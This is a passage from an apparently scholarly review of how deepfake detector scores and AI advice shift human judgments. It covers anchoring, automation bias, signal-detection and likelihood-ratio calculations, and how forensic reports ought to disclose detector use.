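The labels most influenced participants who had read about harm and then used the 30% detector. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who perceive a high risk may prefer a detector that flags too much. But the accounts of harm did not raise perceived risk, which averaged 4.78 on a seven-point scale among those who read them and 4.90 among those who did not. The experiment therefore cannot show that perceived risk was responsible, though the accounts may have affected answers in some other way.

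Participants also followed labels from detectors they said they did not trust. Average trust was 3.75 out of 7 for the 3% detector and 3.62 for the 30% one, both on the distrustful side. People who trusted a detector more did not reliably follow its labels more. An agency therefore can't assume that a detector won't influence sceptical staff.

Participants followed "real" labels more often than "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues compare this with the implied truth effect, in which people treat the absence of a warning as a sign that something is true. A simpler explanation is a general tendency to answer "real", which participants did for about 55% to 60% of all faces. This tendency would make them agree more often with "real" labels. Without answers for unlabelled faces, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

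Labels moved answers by 26 to 35 points in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, compared with 19 in Pearson and colleagues' experiment. Both used the same collection of faces, but Zhou and colleagues picked faces at random, while Pearson and colleagues chose faces that people usually judged correctly. The larger effect fits the pattern in face matching, where labels had more influence on harder comparisons.

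### When people resist or gain from the output

A highly confident output does not always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested a fictitious AI lie detector and found that people were reluctant to follow its highly confident predictions, especially predictions that someone was lying. Participants tended to overestimate their own ability to detect lies, which partly explained their reluctance. The paper also points to the social consequences of a false accusation. An examiner who calls a video fake may be accusing someone of fraud, whereas participants judging anonymous faces were not accusing anyone. Examiners might therefore resist a high detector score in some cases where those participants would follow it.

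Other cues may have little effect on detection. Erscoi and Kinnunen (*I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 2026) asked 47 listeners to find synthetic speech in recordings and varied several trust cues, including labels about where a recording came from. The cues had no significant main effect on detection. However, with so few listeners, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and labels of origin differ from detector scores.

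When people follow a detector, the benefit depends on the material. *Is this real?* found that people performed at chance on face images, while an algorithm was highly accurate. On videos, people outperformed a different algorithm, which was biased toward classifying them as fake. Someone who gave both algorithms the same weight could become more accurate on the images but less accurate on the videos.

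### Explanations and highlighted regions

A score alone gives an examiner no way to check what it is based on. If the software also marks a blurred jawline, the examiner can look there and decide whether the flaw is real. But a mark may lead the examiner to mistake an ordinary shadow for a flaw, or to stop looking elsewhere. Biswas found that the marks can also be unreliable.

There is little evidence yet on which effect is stronger. In a test of *LayLens* (2025), a system that explains in simple language why an image might be a deepfake, 15 people each examined ten images. They preferred the simplified explanations to more complex ones in 65.3% of cases, and 80% said the experience had made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Greater confidence is a drawback if accuracy does not rise with it. All ten images were manipulated, so the test could not show whether the explanations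 would also persuade people that a genuine image was fake. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a November study of repeated exposure to deepfakes, still calls for controlled experiments to establish the effects of detector outputs, uncertainty displays and explanations.

Rettinger and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how highlighted regions affect judgments. Besides the AI classifiers, they tested three forensic platforms that mark suspicious areas but leave the user to decide whether an image is real. Investigators with law enforcement experience interpreted the platforms' output for 100 images, 37 of them genuine. They classed only 38%, 57% or 70% of the genuine images as real, depending on the platform. In one real photograph, a platform had marked repeating architectural textures as copied areas.

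One of the investigators recognised 93% of genuine images by eye alone in a different set. The highlighting may not explain the difference, because the genuine photographs in the platform test included edited ones, so the two sets were not comparable. The investigators were also reporting what each platform's output indicated, which may not have been their own opinion of the image. A fair test would have examiners judge the same images with and without the highlighted regions.

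### Professional examiners

No published experiment appears to have tested how detector scores change the judgments of professional media examiners. The closest studies either leave out the scores or involve a different profession.

In the study by Rettinger and colleagues, the investigator judged 150 images by eye, using only zoom, before anyone ran the classifiers. The investigator was 94% accurate, compared with 66%, 68% and 79% for the three classifiers. When the investigator and a classifier disagreed, the investigator was right 83% to 89% of the time. Following the best classifier in every disagreement would have corrected about six of the investigator's answers and made about 29 correct answers wrong. An examiner this accurate should rarely defer to such a tool, but the study cannot show whether the investigator would have deferred. It also tested only one person on one set of images.

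The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a more realistic role-playing study in which 24 American journalists decided how to verify videos in invented breaking news stories. They could use DeFake, a detector built for journalists. They usually tried traditional methods first, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles such as lack of time. A few relied on it too much, especially when its result matched their first impression. A journalist may then stop checking and miss an error they share with the detector. The published summary gives no comparison with journalists who lacked the detector, so the study shows that some journalists rely on it too much but not how much its output affects their judgments.

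The experiments with untrained people show that a detector's answer can change their judgments of authenticity, even when they distrust it or say they ignored it. That is good reason to take the risk seriously for examiners, though the results probably apply more directly to content moderators and others who judge quickly with little training.

These studies cannot show how large the effect is in forensic casework, but signal detection theory allows a rough estimate of how greater skill might change it. Participants in the study by Pearson and colleagues had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9 and were 19 percentage points more accurate with correct labels than with wrong ones. The investigator in the study by Rettinger and colleagues caught 94% of fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of genuine images, which gives a d′ of about 3.0. If the investigator gave a label the same weight as those participants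 did, the gap would shrink to about two points. If the fakes were good enough to lower the investigator's d′ to 0.9, the gap would return to 19 points.

This calculation may be too optimistic, because examiners may give more weight to software their laboratory has tested than participants gave to an unexplained label. It may also be too pessimistic, because examiners can spend hours on a recording, use other methods and have a colleague check the result. An experiment could settle this by randomly giving examiners a correct score, a wrong score or no score for the same recordings. It would not need many examiners. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) collected 2,544 judgments from 32 intelligence analysts in a randomised test of training, though it did not test the effect of detector scores.

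## Anchoring, automation bias and reasonable use of advice

People's judgments of faces and suspected fakes shift towards an algorithm's output. Researchers often call this anchoring, which suggests a mistake, but whether the term fits depends on why the judgments shift. Someone who follows a good algorithm when the faces are unclear is acting sensibly, and would get more answers wrong without it.

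In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that saw 10 and 45 in a group that saw 65. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order (the answer is 40,320). These students weren't given a starting number, but they probably multiplied the first few terms and adjusted from there. Tversky and Kahneman explained both results by proposing that people start from an initial value and adjust it too little.

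Anchoring therefore means that a judgment stays too close to a value the person saw or worked out beforehand. This is easy to establish in the wheel experiment, because the wheel's number has nothing to do with Africa and any influence is too much. A detector score gives an examiner some information about the video, so it should have some influence on the examiner's judgment.

Three other explanations compete with anchoring, and each predicts something different.

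| Explanation | What moves the judgment | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A value already in mind | People move towards a number they know to be random |
| Automation bias | Deference to a machine | An answer has more influence from a machine than from an equally accurate person, or people stop checking for themselves |
| Contextual bias | Information outside the item | The conclusion changes with a detail such as a confession, while the images and the algorithm's output stay the same |
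| Ordinary advice-taking | The evidence that advice contains | Movement grows with the accuracy of the advice and disappears when the advice is useless |

Anchoring, automation bias and reasonable use of advice can occur in the same judgment, and common measures don't separate them well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice, which the researchers counted as automation bias. That count doesn't show why the experts changed their minds. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

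Researchers usually measure anchoring on advice by the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an examiner first thinks a video is 40% likely to be fake, then sees a score of 90% and settles on 60%, the estimate has moved 20 of the 50 points towards the score, which gives the score a weight of 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* reports an average weight of 0.39 across 346 results. In the wheel experiment, a difference of 55 between the numbers moved the median estimate by 20, a comparable weight of 0.36. A random number had about as much influence as advice usually has, so the size of a shift alone can't show whether it is anchoring.

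To argue that a displayed score anchors viewers, one must show that their judgments shift towards the score, that this happens even when the score carries no information, that the size of the shift does not match the score's reliability, and that viewers cannot undo the shift at will.

### Judgments move towards the output

Most of the experiments on face matching and deepfakes support this premise, and Rosbach and colleagues extend it to experts making numerical estimates. In their study, the AI's estimate influenced pathologists' final answers nearly as much as the pathologists' own earlier estimates did.

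Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that following good advice is reasonable. In an experiment he discusses, Rastogi and colleagues told workers that an AI was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class. Practice examples confirmed the figure, but in the main task the AI was right only about 60% of the time. Its predictions helped workers when it was right, but when it was wrong, workers who saw them did worse than workers who didn't. The researchers blamed anchoring bias for the worse performance. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided it only by ignoring an AI with an apparently excellent record.

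The objection holds against this premise taken alone. The pathologists also became more accurate with the AI, so giving its estimates nearly equal weight may have been good judgment.

It is also unclear whether anchoring affects choices between two answers. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, showed 60 participants a grid of letters for two seconds and asked which of two numbers was the count of "b"s. A hint beforehand, such as "more than 15", did not reliably make them more likely to choose the number nearer the hint. When other participants marked the distances between cities on a visual scale, their estimates moved away from the anchor. The letter experiment was too small to exclude a modest effect. Still, results from typed estimates may not apply to a reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer, "same", and must answer "same" or "different".

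### Judgments move even when the output carries no information

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which people moved their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless. The shift remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice. In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, people failed to disregard numbers that supposedly came from a random generator and had no validity.

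Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same values to some people as advice and to others as arbitrary numbers. The arbitrary numbers still influenced people, but less than the advice did. People's confidence was related to the weight they gave to advice but not to the weight they gave to arbitrary numbers. This suggests that people moved towards the arbitrary numbers without thinking them informative.

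The experiments with random labels on faces look similar but test something else. Howard et al. and Pearson et al. used labels that were right half the time but didn't tell participants this, so participants had good reason to think the labels were informative. Carragher and Hancock came closer with a group who knew that their system was right on only 54.8% of pairs, but that group's average accuracy can't show how much they followed the labels.

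The best objection comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes. It found a large effect overall, with high and low anchors moving estimates about 0.8 of a standard deviation apart. But the evidence points to smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number or one that people merely happen to see. Many anchors may work partly because people take them as hints. A worthless number therefore probably does shift numerical estimates, but by less than the wheel experiment suggests. How much a worthless label shifts judgments of faces is unknown.

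### The movement does not match the reliability

Testing this premise requires knowing how much a label should change a viewer's judgment. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) answer this for aids with two possible outputs. Before looking at the faces, the viewer should replace the general probability that a pair shows the same person with the probability given the label.

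Suppose that the two kinds of pair are equally common and that a label is right with probability a for both kinds. After a "same" label, the odds that the pair shows one person are a/(1 − a), or nine to one for a label that is 90% accurate. In signal detection theory, the faces produce an impression of similarity, x, which averages +d′/2 for same-person pairs and −d′/2 for different-person pairs. An impression of x multiplies the odds by e^(d′x). If both kinds of error cost the same, the viewer should answer "same" whenever the resulting odds exceed one:

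a/(1 − a) × e^(d′x) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the ideal criterion (c):

c = −ln(a/(1 − a))/d′ after a "same" label

c = +ln(a/(1 − a))/d′ after a "different" label

Volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 without labels. Labels that are 90% accurate have 9 to 1 odds of being right. Dividing ln 9 (2.20) by 1.4 puts the ideal criterion at −1.57 after "same" and +1.57 after "different", a gap of about 3.1. Random labels should not move the criterion, because their odds are even and ln 1 is 0.

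The volunteers showed a gap of 0.22. Solving ln(a/(1 − a)) = 0.22 × 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.154 gives a = 0.54, so they responded to the labels as an ideal viewer would if the labels were 54% accurate (roughly 52% to 56%, allowing for the margins of error). The labels were in fact random, so the volunteers relied on them too much. If the labels had been 90% accurate, the same gap would have been about one-fourteenth of the ideal size. Nobody had told the volunteers how accurate the labels were, so the result doesn't show whether they misused what they knew.

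Participants in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment knew that most labels were correct. Excluding "unresolved", three in four labels were right. At a d′ of about 0.97, the ideal gap between the criteria for the two labels is 2 × ln 3 ÷ 0.97, or about 2.3. The gap in participants' averaged answers was 0.60, so they shifted their criterion only about a quarter as much as was ideal. The scarcity of different-person pairs doesn't affect this comparison, because it moves the ideal criterion equally for both labels.

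The calculation also shows that accepting most of an algorithm's errors is not in itself a sign of bias. With a d′ of 1.4 and 90% accurate labels, an ideal viewer would accept about 81% of the wrong "same" labels but still be right on about 91% of all pairs, compared with 76% alone. However, the formula applies only if the viewer and the algorithm err independently. Meyer and Kuchar note that people and aids often receive correlated information, in which case a label adds less information and should move the criterion less.

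Other research finds that people can rely on advice too much or too little. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people kept responding to warnings that had no relation to the danger, yet responded too weakly to good warnings. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that participants adjusted to the quality of their advisers but gave even the better advisers less than the ideal weight.

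This is also the strongest objection to the premise, since people do respond to reliability and usually move too little toward good advice. Collins makes the same point about AI. Anchoring could still be part of the explanation if any displayed value has a small fixed pull and people respond only partly to reliability. Consistent with this, Schultze and colleagues found that the anchoring part of the movement did not depend on the quality of the advice. But doubt about the stated accuracy would produce a similar pattern without anchoring. Someone who suspects that "useless" advice may be slightly useful will move too far toward it, and someone who suspects that a "90% accurate" system may be worse than advertised will move too little.

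### Confident accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* tested people who knew how accurate their adviser was. The 373 participants read short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. A slider beside each account showed how sure a fictitious AI was that the account was true or a lie, and participants answered on an identical slider. The AI was 54% accurate for one group and 89% accurate for the other. The analysis left out anyone who could not recall the AI's accuracy afterwards.

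Answers in the table range from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). The averages are estimates based on the published differences between participants and the AI, whose verdicts averaged about 25 for lies and 75 for true accounts. The last column treats the scale as a probability and shows how far apart the answers should be for someone who relied only on the AI's verdict and its accuracy.

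| AI's accuracy | Average answer after "lie" | Average answer after "true" | Difference | Justified difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 47 | 67 | 20 | 8 |
| 89% | 42 | 72 | 30 | 78 |

People adjusted their judgments too much in response to a nearly useless AI and much too little in response to a good one. They knew how accurate the AI was, so this is better evidence of a mismatch between reliance and accuracy than the face labels provide. However, participants may not have used the slider as a strict probability.

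Averaging can explain part of the participants' resistance to confident accusations. If everyone answered with the average of 64 and the AI's value, they would end up about 10 points away from a hesitant accusation of 45 and 30 points away from a confident one of 5, even with no special dislike of confident accusations. This rule also reproduces the overall averages after both verdicts. The finding that confidence mattered differently for the two AIs disappeared when the researchers included the 120 people they had originally excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

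Still, participants did not simply adopt the AI's accusations. When the AI, which was 89% accurate, called an account a lie, their average answer was barely on the "lie" side. They often reversed its verdicts, and their AUROC was 76%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Those who thought they were better than the AI departed from its verdicts more (correlation of 0.34). The participants learned of no consequences for the people whose accounts they judged, and they might have been more reluctant to accuse someone who stood to lose something.

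### The viewer cannot undo the influence at will

Naser and colleagues report that police officers are sometimes told to disregard the similarity percentages on their screens. Fysh and Bindemann's participants tried to ignore labels but only partly succeeded. In the wheel experiment, rewards for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect.

Extra time may not help either. Across four studies with 898 participants, Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that people anchored less when they had longer to answer. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more after high anchors than after low ones, and a time limit did not reliably change that gap. Rosbach and colleagues did find that time pressure increased the AI's influence on pathologists, but the pathologists may have had good reason to trust their own estimates less when hurried.

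One objection is that people have some control over this influence. The gap in c was less than half as large when Fysh and Bindemann told participants to ignore the labels. Participants also knew that most labels were right, so some may have chosen to use them despite the instruction. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers many experiments besides the wheel, points to weaker effects when people have incentives or help to correct the bias. The evidence supports the more modest premise that telling people to ignore an output does not reliably remove its influence.

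### Which uses of the word hold up

If "anchoring" means only that people's answers end up closer to the output, the experiments support it, but "influence" would describe the same result without implying a mistake. If it means a pull that persists when people know a value is worthless, the evidence comes from numerical estimates. For "same" and "different" labels, "criterion shift" describes what researchers have measured without assuming a cause. Calling an effect "automation bias" requires evidence that people respond differently because the advice comes from a machine, but Howard and colleagues found similar effects for labels from computers and people, and Hütter and Fiedler found no difference between advice from a human and advice from a computer.

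The distinction matters to an agency choosing a remedy. Better information about a detector's accuracy could help staff who misjudge how reliable it is, but it won't be enough for staff whose judgments shift towards any number on the screen. For a court, the cause matters less, because an examiner who gives a score the right weight still delivers an opinion that partly depends on the score.

An experiment could separate bias from reasonable use of advice by varying the accuracy of the labels and telling participants how accurate they are. For the random labels, participants would watch a coin toss decide each one. For the others, they would first practise with feedback, because people follow new advisers before learning how good the advice is. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* found that advice from a new teacher had a substantial effect the first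 time participants saw it. The experiment would also need to include pairs without labels, to measure d′, and pay participants for correct answers.

The table shows the gap in c that different kinds of viewer would produce at a d′ of 1.4. The fixed pull of 0.22 is only an example.

| Accuracy of labels | Ideal use | Half the ideal weight | Fixed pull only | Half the weight plus fixed pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
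| 50% (coin toss) | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.14 | 1.57 | 0.22 | 1.79 |

If labels were tested at a single accuracy level, such as 60%, someone who used advice cautiously would be almost impossible to distinguish from someone swayed equally by labels of any accuracy. With all four levels, a shift in judgments toward labels chosen by coin toss would indicate anchoring, and the increase in that shift when labels are 90% accurate would show how much people respond to reliability. Telling half of the participants that the same labels came from a person with the same accuracy would also test for automation bias.

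## When a detector score and an examiner's opinion count as separate evidence

When a court hears that a detector flagged a video and that an examiner thinks it is fake, it must decide how much the examiner's opinion adds to the detector score. This is true even if the examiner gave the score the right weight. Likelihood ratios make it possible to calculate how much the opinion adds.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of fakes and 10% of real videos. A flag is eight times as probable for a fake as for a real video, so its likelihood ratio is 8. An examiner working without the detector calls 70% of fakes and 20% of real videos fake, so that opinion has a ratio of 3.5. The ratio tells the court how far to move from the odds it started with:

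odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If there is one fake for every ten real videos, a flag raises the odds that a video is fake from 1:10 to 8:10, a probability of 44%. The flagged video still has a 56% chance of being real. Treating that chance as 10%, because the detector flags only 10% of real videos, is an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) discusses how examiners can present evidence without encouraging this error.

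Reporting a ratio also divides the work sensibly between the examiner and the court. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* that the examiner reports how strong the evidence is, while the court sets the starting odds and decides how sure it needs to be.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

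Even a well-calibrated detector's score is not a likelihood ratio, because it also depends on the share of fakes in the calibration data. A score of 92% corresponds to odds of 11.5 to 1, and dividing those odds by the odds of a fake in the calibration data gives the likelihood ratio. The ratio is 11.5 if half of the calibration videos were fake, but only about 1.3 (11.5 ÷ 9) if nine in ten were, which makes the same score almost worthless as evidence.

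The calibration data must also resemble the evidence in the case. Negroni and colleagues built five small detectors for synthetic speech, each trained to find one kind of flaw, such as an unnaturally smooth spectrum. They converted raw scores into likelihood ratios by comparing the scores of known real and known fake recordings, and they tried four sets of fakes. Only one set gave usable ratios, and it pooled several kinds of synthetic speech from the collection that also supplied the test recordings. The ratios from the other three sets were so misleading that a court would have done better to ignore them.

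### When two ratios may be multiplied

For a flag and an opinion together, the calculation is:

ratio for both = ratio for the flag × P("fake" opinion | fake, flagged) ÷ P("fake" opinion | real, flagged)

The last two terms describe the examiner's answers on videos that the detector has flagged. Their ratio is guaranteed to equal the examiner's usual 3.5 only if the examiner's and detector's answers are conditionally independent. Among fakes, the examiner must be equally likely to answer "fake" whether or not the detector has flagged the video, and the same must hold among real videos. The detector and examiner may still agree most of the time, because both respond to whether the video is fake, but independence fails when something else links their answers.

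Suppose a detector is 8 times as likely to flag a fake video as a real one, and an examiner working alone answers "fake" for 70% of fakes and 20% of real videos, a ratio of 3.5. If the two judgments are independent, agreement on "fake" is 8 × 3.5 = 28 times as likely for a fake video as for a real one. If the examiner instead sees the detector's answer, adopts it half the time and otherwise judges alone, the examiner answers "fake" for 50% + 35% = 85% of flagged fakes and 50% + 10% = 60% of flagged real videos. The examiner's opinion then adds a factor of only 85 ÷ 60, or 1.42, and agreement is about 11 times as likely for a fake video as for a real one.

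The table applies this to 1,000 fakes and 10,000 real videos.

| How often the examiner adopts the detector's answer | Fakes that both call fake | Real videos that both call fake | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 560 | 200 | 28 | 74% |
| Half the time | 680 | 600 | 11 | 53% |
| Always | 800 | 1,000 | 8 | 44% |

The examiner influenced by the detector confirms more of its correct flags than an independent examiner would, but also three times as many of its wrong ones. A court that knew the two agreed, but didn't know the detector had influenced the examiner, would put the probability of a fake at 74% instead of 53%.

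The example assumes that the examiner copies at random. In the face matching experiment with time pressure, people switched to wrong labels mostly when their first answer had been a guess. Such copying does less harm because it replaces judgments that contained little information. But even in the best case, if an examiner adopted half of the detector's answers, agreement between the two would be worth no more than 16.

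An examiner who sees a high detector score and still calls the video real can provide as much evidence as one who never saw the score. In this example, when the detector flags a video and the examiner calls it real, the combined ratio is 3 whether or not the examiner sometimes copies the detector, because every disagreement comes from a video the examiner judged independently.

Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes a case in which two pieces of evidence influenced each other. A Texas court convicted Josiah Sutton of rape based on the victim's identification and a DNA analyst's report that he was a possible source of a mixed sample. The analyst knew about the identification before doing the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. The jury heard two pieces of evidence that seemed to support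 each other, but later DNA testing proved that Sutton was not a source and that both were wrong.

### Errors with a shared cause

Hiding the score from the examiner keeps the examiner from copying it, but the same blur or compression can still cause errors by both the examiner and the detector. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 real videos are heavily compressed, and compression makes real videos look fake to both.

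| Real videos | Detector flags | Examiner calls fake | Both call fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 heavily compressed | 42% | 60% | 504 |
| 8,000 others | 2% | 10% | 16 |
| All 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 520 |

The overall error rates are the same as before, and the examiner has never seen a score, but the detector and examiner now both call 520 real videos fake instead of 200. If compression is as common among fakes as among real videos and doesn't affect how either judges fakes, they are about 11 times as likely to agree that a video is fake when it is fake as when it is real (56% ÷ 5.2%), which is about the same ratio as when the examiner copies the detector half the time.

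Blinding cannot remove this dependence, but using error rates from similar material can. Among heavily compressed videos, the detector's ratio is 80 ÷ 42 = 1.9 and the examiner's is 70 ÷ 60 = 1.2. The two are independent within that group, so a court may multiply the ratios to get 2.2. For the other videos, agreement between the detector and the examiner gives a ratio of 280, so the average of 11 describes neither group well.

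Real detectors share errors too. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran three openly available detectors on 2,000 real photographs and 2,000 AI-generated images. Two of them wrongly flagged 336 and 110 of the photographs, respectively. If those errors had been independent, they would have coincided on about 18 photographs, but the published counts imply that they coincided on at least 32. Agreement between at least two of the three detectors therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 42, compared with 74 under independence. The two detectors use the same underlying image model, which may explain some of the overlap. The overlap between a detector's errors and a person's needs to be measured separately.

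A score can also enter the calculation through the starting odds. Biswas notes that moderation systems escalate content according to the detector's confidence, so an examiner may receive a video because of its score. In the first example, the odds of a fake are 1 to 10 among all videos but 8 to 10 among flagged ones. If a blind examiner then calls a flagged video fake, the odds become 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%. Someone who starts from 8 to 10 and multiplies by the detector's ratio again counts the score twice and gets 96%.

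Examiners may start with their own view of how likely media is to be fake. Casu, Guarnera and colleagues (2023), in *GenAI Mirage*, use "impostor bias" for a tendency to presume that media is AI-generated before assessing its content. If an examiner's opinion includes that presumption, it reflects more than the strength of the evidence, and the court may then add its own suspicion to the examiner's.

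### Whether a score is task-relevant

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US federal advisory body, stated in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that examiners should rely solely on information relevant to their task. Under the formal test that Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) set out in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, information is task-relevant if it changes the probability of the examined evidence, given that the hypothesis is true or given that it is false. For example, the surface a fingerprint came from is relevant because it affects how the print looks, whoever left it, but a suspect's confession is not relevant because it has no effect on the ridges.

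On one view, examiners should use a detector score because it is an instrument reading that comes from the file itself, unlike a confession or a criminal record. Examiners already rely on software to reveal things they can't see. *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, 2025), from the US digital evidence working group SWGDE, lists sensor noise, compression patterns and metadata among the things to examine. Detectors also pick up traces in some fakes that people miss. Somebody has to judge whether a score means anything for a dark, twice-compressed clip, and an examiner is better equipped to do that than a juror.

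The opposing view is that a score is an unexplained conclusion. A noise map leaves the examiner to work out whether the video is fake, but "92% fake" gives an answer without showing why, so an examiner who follows it adds nothing. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) quotes the psychologist Jeff Kukucka's argument that an untrained person who always knew the DNA result and followed it could compare fingerprints quite accurately, but that nobody should call that person an expert or give the opinion any independent value.

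The Commission's test does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on how one describes the score. Gebharter and Sikorski do not discuss detectors, but in a similar example, a fingerprint expert learns what another expert concluded from the same prints. They class this information as task-irrelevant and treat the other expert's conclusion as depending on who left the print, but not on the print itself. A detector score does depend on the file, so it better fits another of their arrangements, in which the extra information is an effect of the evidence. They found no realistic example of this arrangement. Such information passes the test, because even if we already know that a video is fake, we can learn more about what the file contains from a high score.

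Forensic bodies also differ on which information counts as relevant. SWGDE tells laboratories to limit task-irrelevant information, but it treats another party's access to the imagery and skill to alter it as relevant. Skill plausibly passes the Commission's test because a clumsy forger leaves more traces, but access alone seems to fail it because it changes how likely an alteration was before the imagery is examined, which is for the court to consider. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found that analysts did not agree on which information is relevant, and concluded that each discipline needs to agree on this before it can manage such information properly.

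Different software could narrow the dispute. Negroni and colleagues built five small detectors, each of which reports evidence of a specific flaw that an examiner can look for independently. Such a report is closer to an instrument reading than a single verdict on the whole recording is. But this approach is less accurate, and even combined, the five detectors misclassified about 20% of real recordings and about 20% of fake ones.

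CSAFE researchers think that even information highly relevant to examiners' task may sometimes bias them, and that they might do better to see it only after making a preliminary judgment.

### If the influence makes the examiner more accurate

Thompson reports that a forensic scientist objected to worries about influence by asking, "if this so-called bias leads toward the truth, is it really a bias?" In the worked example, the detector's influence does make the examiner more accurate. An examiner who adopts the detector's answer half the time calls 75% of fakes and 15% of real videos fake, compared with 70% and 20% when working alone. This raises the ratio for the examiner's opinion from 3.5 to 5. Sikorski and Gebharter also cite research suggesting that knowing the DNA result can make fingerprint experts more reliable in some cases.

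But the court receives the detector's score as well as the opinion. A laboratory that tests its examiners with the score on the screen will measure a ratio of 5 and can honestly report it. If the court multiplies this by the detector's 8, it gets 40 and a probability of 80%. The correct figures are still 11 and 53%. The examiner has become more accurate, but the two findings together are weaker evidence than before and appear to be stronger. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox and describes the underlying mistake as double counting, because the examiner uses a piece of evidence to resolve a doubt and the jury then counts it again.

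In response to a comparison with doctors, Thompson says a forensic examiner is more like the specialist who reads a scan than the doctor who considers a patient's whole history and makes the final diagnosis. In one study Thompson cites, specialists reading heart scans gave many more false positives when they knew the patient's other clinical information. The stronger the evidence, the more a small increase in errors weakens it. If a blind examiner wrongly declares a match once in 10,000 comparisons, an influence that raises this to twice in 10,000 halves the value of a match, other things being equal.

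The objection succeeds when the person who sees the score also makes the final decision. A content moderator who removes a video after looking at both the score and the clip isn't passing on two findings, so accuracy is what matters. The objection fails when a later decision-maker counts the findings separately. In Scotland, as Ali notes, crucial facts in a criminal case need support from a second independent source, and it's doubtful that an opinion based partly on the score would count as independent support.

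Nobody knows how often double counting changes verdicts. Sikorski and Gebharter cite a simulation in which task-irrelevant information made verdicts worse, but they say that no one has tested the effect on real verdicts and that such a study may be impossible.

The dispute over task relevance is easier to resolve once it's clear what the court will receive. For courts that treat all findings as independent, Gebharter and Sikorski propose that experts use only information the court won't receive separately. A laboratory could follow this by hiding the score from the examiner and reporting both findings, or by letting the examiner use the score and reporting one combined opinion. It should not show the examiner the score and then present the score and the opinion as two findings.

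Gebharter and Sikorski are more permissive if the court understands how the findings are connected. They say the expert may then use the result of another analysis of the same material, because the court will set that result aside once it has the expert's conclusion. But this assumes that the expert's conclusion settles the question. The influenced examiner's opinion is worth 5 by itself, and learning that the detector agreed should raise this to 11. A court that ignored the detector's result would therefore give the evidence too little weight, though multiplying 5 by 8 to get 40 would be a larger mistake. To weigh the evidence more accurately, the court needs to know how the examiner used the score.

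### What a report should disclose

According to the National Commission on Forensic Science, an examiner's records should allow another qualified analyst to understand and evaluate all the work and interpret the data independently. For an examination that involved a detector, the disclosures might look like this invented example:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| When the examiner saw the score | 14:20, after recording a first opinion at 14:05 |
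| Detector and version | Version 3.2, threshold 0.5 |
| Tested error rates on similar material | Flagged 72% of fakes and 24% of real clips among 400 compressed phone videos |
| Opinion before the score | Weak support for "fake", from an irregular jawline |
| Opinion after the score | Moderate support for "fake", with no new features found |
| Other detectors used | One, which classed the video as real |

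Recording when the examiner saw the score shows which observations it could have influenced. SWGDE already asks examiners to document their work as they do it. If the request for the examination mentioned the score, the examiner saw it before opening the file, and the report should make that clear.

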